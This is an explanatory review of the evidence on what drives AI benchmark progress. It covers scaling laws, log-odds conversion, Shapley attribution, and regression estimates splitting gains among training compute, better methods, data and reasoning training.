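# What drives progress on AI benchmarks: the evidence on compute, methods, data and testing

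## What counts as benchmark progress and how it is divided among causes

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, a standard benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Experts wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports human scores on the larger set of 448 questions from which Diamond is drawn. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour online. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65% right.

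Language models went from just above guessing to nearly full marks on the GPQA Diamond benchmark in little more than three years. The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on new models, lists scores of 30.6% for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 50.3% for GPT-4o of May 2024, 73.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 95.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview of February 2026. Over the same years, developers used far more computation for training, changed their methods, improved their data and taught models to reason at length before answering. They also knew which tests people would look at. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributed to the rise.

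Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best scores with the gap that chance could produce on a test of that length. Vals AI's top five are within 1.5 percentage points, or three questions out of 198, while sampling error alone could separate equally good models by about 4 points. Akhtar and colleagues assume somewhat more noise than that, and by their index 29 of 60 text benchmarks show saturation, older ones more often than newer ones. When the top models cluster at a low score, they call it stagnation instead, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Saturation makes progress harder to explain because further improvements in models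 barely change the score.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns from worked examples, feedback or rewards for correct answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in both stages. Researchers usually estimate pre-training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than forty times as much.

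Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on GPQA Diamond. Llama 2 scored 25% and Llama 3.1 scored 51%. The difference could reflect the year of work on data and training methods between the two models, as well as compute.

Post-training makes it harder to divide progress among causes, because it can shift scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering, adds to the difficulty. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that improvements increasingly come from these later stages, although more pre-training compute still helps.

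The link between compute and performance is clearest in pre-training, where researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws. The best known gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. If developers divide their compute sensibly between model size and data, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same proportion. A graph of the removable loss against compute is then a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

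### Why scores follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores cannot go below zero or above 100%, so they do not follow a straight line. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape of their curve from the scaling law. Suppose a question requires 100 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time almost never answers correctly (0.003%). At 99% per token it succeeds on 37% of questions, at 99.9% on 90%, and at 99.99% on 99%. The error per token falls tenfold at each step, while the score stays near zero at first, then rises quickly, and then slows as it approaches 100%.

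If the loss per token is L and an answer takes T tokens, accuracy is e^(−LT). L falls as a power of compute, so accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows an S-curve. Near the top, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving the errors means halving the loss, which Fogelson and colleagues estimate takes about 90 times more training compute. The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, which fails when a model corrects its own mistakes. Data support the general shape, though. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted logistic curves, the standard symmetrical S, to two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a general capability measure extracted from many benchmarks rises in line with log compute. The lower bend is visible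 on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI found that most models scored near chance below 10²⁴ FLOP and that scores rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above that level.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the same curve to pass rates during reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards correct answers. A simpler reason to expect this curve is that every test is too hard for some models and too easy for others, and scores track ability only in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this to put many benchmarks on one scale.

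Percentage points are a poor unit of progress when scores follow an S-curve. Hernandez and Brown remarked in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes about 99.8% of the errors and the second about 45%. Researchers therefore often convert scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are correct. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. If scores follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, the conversion turns that curve into a straight line, so a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount wherever a model starts.

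On multiple-choice tests researchers often correct for guessing first, by rescaling so that chance counts as 0% and full marks as 100%. The GPQA Diamond results then look like this:

| Model | Score | Corrected for guessing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 7.4% | −2.52 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | 33.7% | −0.68 |
| o1 | 73.2% | 64.3% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 93.9% | 2.74 |

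The three steps are nearly equal in raw points (20, 23 and 22), but the last is the largest in log-odds, at about 2.2 compared with 1.8 and 1.3 for the other two.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use log-odds to analyze the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In their data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. They also divide gains among causes in log-odds, because raw scores follow a curve and treating it as a straight line would bias the shares. A straight line in log-odds is still an approximation, since log-odds straighten only a symmetrical S-shaped curve and the one Fogelson and colleagues derive is lopsided. Mertens and colleagues tried more flexible versions and got similar results.

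### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Even in log-odds, a gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. If the old method would need compute C′ to match the new method's performance at compute C, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if a new method with 1 unit of compute matches the old method with 4 units, the gain is 4.

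Effective compute is the compute actually spent multiplied by the efficiency gain from a new method. If the new method needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same score, a developer who spends 10 units has 40 units of effective compute, and should get the score that the old method would have reached with 40. On a graph of performance against log compute, the new method moves the whole curve to the left. A newsletter from Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Many papers call the same thing algorithmic progress.

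Dividing a method's gain in log-odds by the fitted line's slope gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, so a method that adds 0.40 to the log-odds is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.40/0.79), or about 3.2.

Often nobody has trained the old method at the size required, so the best available figure is a bound. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20. They also warn that a gain of 20 on one benchmark is usually less useful than 20 times the training compute, because a calculator helps with arithmetic while more compute tends to help with nearly everything.

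Treating the gain as a single multiplier also assumes the two curves are parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gain as a function of compute, because some gains grow with scale.

### Dividing the credit

When two causes act together, the credit for each can depend on the order in which one counts them. Take an invented benchmark on which a developer could have changed the method, the amount of compute, or both:

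| | Old compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 55% |
| New method | 50% | 75% |

The score rises from 40 to 75, a gain of 35 points. If compute is added first, it contributes 15 points (40 to 55) and the method contributes 20 (55 to 75). If the method is added first, it contributes 10 points (40 to 50) and compute contributes 25 (50 to 75). Both divisions are arithmetically correct. They differ because 10 of the points appear only when both causes are present, and each division credits those points to whichever cause is added second.

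Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members, deal with this by averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Compute gets 20 points, the average of 15 and 25, and the method gets 15, the average of 20 and 10. The shares add up to the full gain of 35. There are six possible orders with three causes and 24 with four.

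If the causes add up in log-odds, as the equation of Mertens and colleagues assumes, the order in which they are counted doesn't matter. In the invented case they do not add up, so averaging over the orders is still necessary. The average gives compute 57% of the gain, almost exactly its share in raw points.

A Shapley share also only divides up the gain, and does not measure how far the score would fall without one of the causes. Without the extra compute, this developer would have lost 25 points (75 down to 50), and without the new method 20 (75 down to 55). Those losses add up to 45 points, more than the whole gain. For predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing, the relevant figure is the 25-point loss rather than compute's 20-point Shapley share.

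### Observed models and controlled experiments

All of this requires a score in every cell of the table, but in practice some cells are empty because no developer spends a record budget on a method it has already given up.

One way around this is an observational estimate, which fits a formula to existing models and uses it to fill the gaps. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the size, training data, publication date and loss of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling law above and let effective parameters and effective data grow by a constant percentage every year, even if the actual N and D stay the same. They use the fitted growth rate to measure progress. Because the formula is not linear, its coefficients don't directly give each cause's share of progress, so they use Shapley values to calculate the shares.

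The method covers the models that people care about, at full size. Its main weakness is that budgets grew as methods improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they cannot use their model to distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Companies also seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates for several of them. When they left those models out, scaling was still the main driver at the frontier.

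Experiments separate causes by changing one thing at a time. In an ablation, researchers remove or revert a single component and measure the effect. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Improvements overlap, so multiplying published gains together can overstate their joint effect nearly threefold.

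Experiments of this kind give persuasive evidence about what causes an improvement, but weak evidence about its size in large models. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs had about 29 million parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. They also measured loss, so it is unclear how much of an improvement would show up in benchmark scores after post-training.

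The first influential measurement came from Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, who retrained a series of later image-recognition designs to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. The target was AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting a photograph as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, while Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain. They then multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs, and estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5 million times in six years. They called this last step speculative. The 44-fold figure is also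 rather fragile, because it would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped training when it was within a fraction of a point of its final accuracy. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI objects that the approach is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold, and uses a fitted model instead to divide the ImageNet gains among their causes.

Researchers offer five explanations for progress on language model benchmarks. Some hold that growth in training compute accounts for most of each new high score. Others find that better methods, such as new network designs and training procedures, have mattered about as much. A third view is that much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Since the arrival of models like o1, a growing body of work has traced the latest gains to reasoning training and to the compute that models use while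 answering. Some of the rise may also come from preparation for the tests themselves, which can raise a score much more than it improves the ability being tested.

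## The case that compute explains most gains at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues make the best statistical case for training compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with scores from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The rest include proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers estimate that the best model in the last part of that period used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in the first part, and they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

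### The regression

One equation covers all the models:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score y, after correction for guessing. β₀ is a constant, C is the model's training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. Models are grouped into three release periods, and all models in a period share the same period effect δ, which captures efficiency gains that spread through the whole field. All models from one company share the same developer effect ν, which captures private advantages such as better data or engineering, the "secret sauce" of the study's title. The residual ε is whatever remains for the individual model, including specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

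The fitted slope, β, is 0.79, meaning that log-odds rise by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. At the same compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period, which ended in September 2023. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would take about 7.5 times as much compute, or 10^(0.69/0.79).

The same conversion shows large gaps between developers. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and the most efficient companies get about 61 times as much. Models from a single company also differ widely. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

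### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

These factors are large, but compute at the frontier grew by much more. The best model in the first period's data was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 30.2% after correction for guessing. The best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Since 5,000 is about 10^3.7, compute contributes 0.79 × 3.7, or 2.9. The 7.5-fold efficiency gain contributes 0.7. Mertens and colleagues did the same sum for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%:

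| Contribution in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared efficiency | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to 89%, more than the actual rise. The shared efficiency gain alone would have raised it to 46%. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than Llama 2 did, when each is compared with other models from its own company.

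The right-hand column shows a very different kind of progress, a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15%, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared and developer-specific efficiency contributed about equally. With small developers included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure is somewhat overstated, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model, and the 10^21.4 FLOP leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

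Mertens and colleagues also report that compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages divide up the level of each score, so they depend on an arbitrary choice of where to start counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run, while starting at 10²² FLOP gives 52% and 81%. The share rises either way. The table's breakdown of the gain is better evidence because the starting point cancels out.

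### Why compute explains only a third of the differences among all models

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains in the residual. Compute could still be the dominant factor at the frontier, because it can explain most of the difference between models that used very different amounts of it even if it explains little of the difference between models that used similar amounts.

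Many models in the sample used similar amounts of compute. Hobbyists and small companies often train an existing open-weight model a little further, and 770 of the leaderboard's models derive from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assign each of these versions the training data of its base model, so versions of the same base have the same recorded compute. In the regression, compute therefore cannot explain differences between their scores. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share of the variation in scores rises to 45%.

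Shared efficiency gains account for only 3–10% of the variation, depending on the sample, but they could still be important. A gain that benefits every model released in a period creates no differences among those models.

### Mathematics, science questions and a single model family

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. Compute was again the largest component at the frontier, with a share of 73%, compared with 75% in the earlier analysis. The shared efficiency gain was larger, at 11-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold before. The researchers suggest that some developers may have worked specifically on mathematics.

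Epoch AI also found that scores on MATH Level 5 rise with training compute. Its figure for GPQA Diamond, about 12 points per tenfold increase above 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from comparing different companies' models, so it includes the effect of anything else that improved as budgets grew. The trend also has big exceptions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% a year later with a twentieth of the compute. Denain (2025) points out in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that the trend leaves out many of the top performers, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

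Comparing models from one family removes much of the difference in methods. In Epoch AI's results, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released together, scored 25%, 45% and 51% on GPQA Diamond. Meta trained them on similar amounts of text, so the largest took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, and scores rose by an average of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. The margins of error are several points, and the smallest model was at chance level, but this is fairly direct evidence that compute raises scores when the method stays nearly the same.

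In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow similarly used the trend across eight Llama 3 models to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. However, it came out two years after GPT-4, so better methods may account for part of the gain.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

The 5,000-fold figure depends on the training compute of a single model, GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI did not disclose. Mertens and colleagues took their estimate from Alan D. Thompson's website, LifeArchitect. Thompson estimates a model's parameter count, assumes a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and adjusts the result using what the developer has said about compute, hardware, training time and data. For GPT-4.5 this gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A model with 5 trillion parameters would have to train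 on about 130 trillion tokens to use that much compute, more than eight times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on.

GPT-4.5's training compute can be estimated independently from the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed. Multiplying these figures gives between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the LifeArchitect figure.

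Two other estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are in the same range as the hardware estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a natural scale for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The ratio tmychow used, ten times GPT-4's compute, would give 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models has a lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure appears to be inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it to explain those scores would be circular.

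Keeping the slope at 0.79, the sum can be redone with smaller values:

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's contribution in log-odds | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (LifeArchitect) | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 115% |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 500-fold | 2.1 | 84% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ (ten times GPT-4) | 260-fold | 1.9 | 75% |
| 9 × 10²⁵ (lowest hardware estimate) | 110-fold | 1.6 | 64% |

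Compute is still the largest component in every row. With 500-fold growth, GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient, because the individual model's contribution shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.5. Part of the −1.3 probably came from an error in the compute figure.

The result also depends on the starting model. Llama 2 was the best model in the data in the first period, but it was behind the real frontier, because OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, within that period. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew perhaps 10- to 20-fold, far less than 5,000-fold. That growth corresponds to a gain of 0.8 to 1.0 in log-odds. Starting from GPT-4 would also make the gain to be explained smaller, so this doesn't show that compute's share was low.

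When Mertens and colleagues leave out the 16 models with guessed figures, the endpoint is DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 of a gain that works out at 1.8 from the two scores. (The total printed in the study is 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of the components.)

This check appears to overstate the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation with all of the model's roughly 670 billion parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, another LessWrong discussion, puts the pre-training compute of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI also counts only active parameters for such models. On that basis, compute grew about fourfold from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3 and contributes 0.5, roughly a quarter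 of the gain. Most of the rest would then come from better methods and data, including the mixture-of-experts design.

### The slope among larger models

These calculations also depend on the slope, which has a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 1.2 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.47 for the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute. With that slope, 500-fold growth in compute contributes 1.3 log-odds, or half of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

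A flatter slope among large models could mean that compute has diminishing returns on this test, or it could be an artefact of errors in the compute figures. Random errors flatten a fitted line, and the guessed figures are mainly for large proprietary models. Overstating the compute of the biggest models also flattens the line. If the flattening is an artefact, more accurate figures would make the slope steeper, and compute would explain more of the gains.

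Efficiency gains are even harder to estimate. The shared gain is 7.5-fold in the full sample. For all 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of about 2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, but for the larger half of those models they imply about 50-fold. In the full sample, the whole gain also appears by the middle period, and the last period adds nothing. These results don't fit a steady improvement across the field, and they may partly reflect which models happened to be in each group. Selection bias is also a concern, because developers tend to spend large budgets on methods that have already worked.

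Relying mainly on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, adds further doubt. It tests broad knowledge, and larger models can store more facts, so it may favour compute more than a programming test would. Epoch AI analyst Josh You, for example, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

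### GPT-5 and later models

The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models because there were no figures for their inference compute. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded models, including o1, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest component.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole-numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If it did use less, other improvements more than made up for the reduction.

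Epoch AI attributes this mainly to reasoning training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so developers could multiply post-training compute at little cost. In its illustration, a developer using the new methods spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to get performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving on pre-training a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. It thinks OpenAI applied the methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because applying them at that size would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up.

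GPT-5 fit a wider trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. At the slope of 0.79, a threefold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of less than 0.4 log-odds. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

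Those who emphasise compute can reply that the final training run is too narrow a measure. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A large model can also produce training data for a smaller one. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, describes OpenAI using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. Counting all of this would restore a larger role for compute, but Mertens and colleagues tested a different claim, about the compute that went into each model.

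Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon make up much of the total, and increasing it further would require more total compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader, with 166 points, on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Without compute figures for these models, the scores can't be used to check the forecast or to extend the regression beyond March 2025.

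Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than this for a while by using a bigger share of the chips. If they grew only 2.5-fold a year, compute would add about 0.3 log-odds a year on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.55 at the earlier fivefold rate. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth slows, because progress would have to rely more on better methods.

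## The case that better methods matter about as much as compute

The claim that better methods have contributed about as much as compute comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which attributed progress on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, roughly equally to the two. Two years later, Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, extended the approach to language models. They found that methods had improved about as fast as in image recognition, but that growth in compute had contributed more than methods had. Both studies are observational and use a model's publication date as a stand-in for the quality of its methods.

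Research on other kinds of software made a roughly even split plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a comparison in which researchers ran new optimisation programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Over about 20 years, computers became about 20 times faster, while the programs improved about ninefold on linear problems and about 50-fold on a harder type in which some quantities must be whole numbers. In computer chess, hardware contributed about twice as much as software. Nobody can calculate from theory how much training a neural network design needs to reach a given accuracy, so Erdil and Besiroglu used statistics instead.

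### A hundred image models

They collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and publication year of roughly a hundred models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any paper, and left out later re-implementations of old designs because those may benefit from better software libraries. Their formula for accuracy P multiplies two S-curves:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

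C = α₁ + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, and because the formula multiplies them, a shortage of either keeps accuracy low. The formula represents better methods only through the year. One extra year adds 0.159 to C, the same as raising the logarithm of compute by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which takes about 2.8 times as much compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months on average, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The year's coefficient in the data equation is too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the improvement in methods seems to have let developers get more out of compute.

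They used Shapley values to divide the gain between pairs of well-known models:

| Older model | Newer model | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, summarises the results as about 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data. This split describes the whole period fairly well, but methods contributed more early on and less later. Measuring the gains in log-odds changes the shares by only a few percentage points.

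The nine-month halving time is shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining image models. Erdil and Besiroglu say this is because retraining old designs with modern software libraries hides some of the progress, and because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. When they analyze different accuracy targets, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% to 6.7 months at 80% and less than one month at 88%. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach the highest scores, so nearly all the progress at that level appears to come from better methods.

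### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues studied language models using three collections of text that researchers had long used to test them: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, but only about 231 had all the information they needed. They dropped about 50 more from the main analysis by including at most three models per paper. The results are for loss, not scores on tests such as MMLU.

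Their formula replaces the parameters N and training tokens D of the scaling law with effective quantities:

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where a = αα′ and b = ββ′. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters and the same amount of training data, but one came out a year later. The formula predicts a lower loss for the later model, and the date is the only thing in the formula that can account for the difference.

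Calendar time therefore stands in for every change that the formula leaves out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, economists' measure of the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. In AI, the residual includes new network designs and training procedures, better training text, longer inputs and changes in how researchers run the tests. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the reduction in loss from the move to longer inputs was 10–60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress together.

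Training data can have an even larger effect. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set, without enlarging it, cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. By their estimate, better methods lower perplexity by around 10% a year, so this one change in data had the same effect as almost four years of better methods. They expect this kind of change to have affected only a few models in their sample.

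The date also does not show what caused the methods to improve or to produce gains. Compute budgets grew steadily over the same years, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, more than the passing of time, may account for most of the measured progress.

### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Dividing each date coefficient by the matching exponent gives the rate of progress. In the first version of the study, the exponent for parameters (α) was 0.068 and the date coefficient (a) was 0.004, so effective parameters grew at a rate of 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year. For data, the exponent (β) was 0.040 and the date coefficient (b) was 0.036, a rate of 0.90 a year. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year. The halving time is ln 2 divided by this rate, or 0.72 years (between eight and nine months). Ho and colleagues report a median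 of 8.4 months across resampled data.

The study estimates the overall rate much more reliably than its two components. Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero, and resampled fits with a higher value for one tend to have a lower value for the other, so the study is weak evidence about whether better methods saved parameters or data. The overall rate was also fairly stable when the researchers changed the formula. They compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a median estimate of 7.8 months.

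If the required compute halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of eight months gives 2^1.5, or 2.8, which researchers usually round to 3. The same conversion puts the published estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Halving time in months (interval) | Yearly factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Language, first version of Ho and colleagues | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
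| Language, final version, preferred formula | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Language, final version, headline figure | about 8 (2 to 22) | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) |

The last row's interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year is a later correction. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the researchers calculated it with updated data, while the central estimate stayed at about 3. He also mentions a bug in the original code, which did not change the numbers much. In the final version of the study, the researchers warn that there is reason to doubt the extremely fast rates at the upper end.

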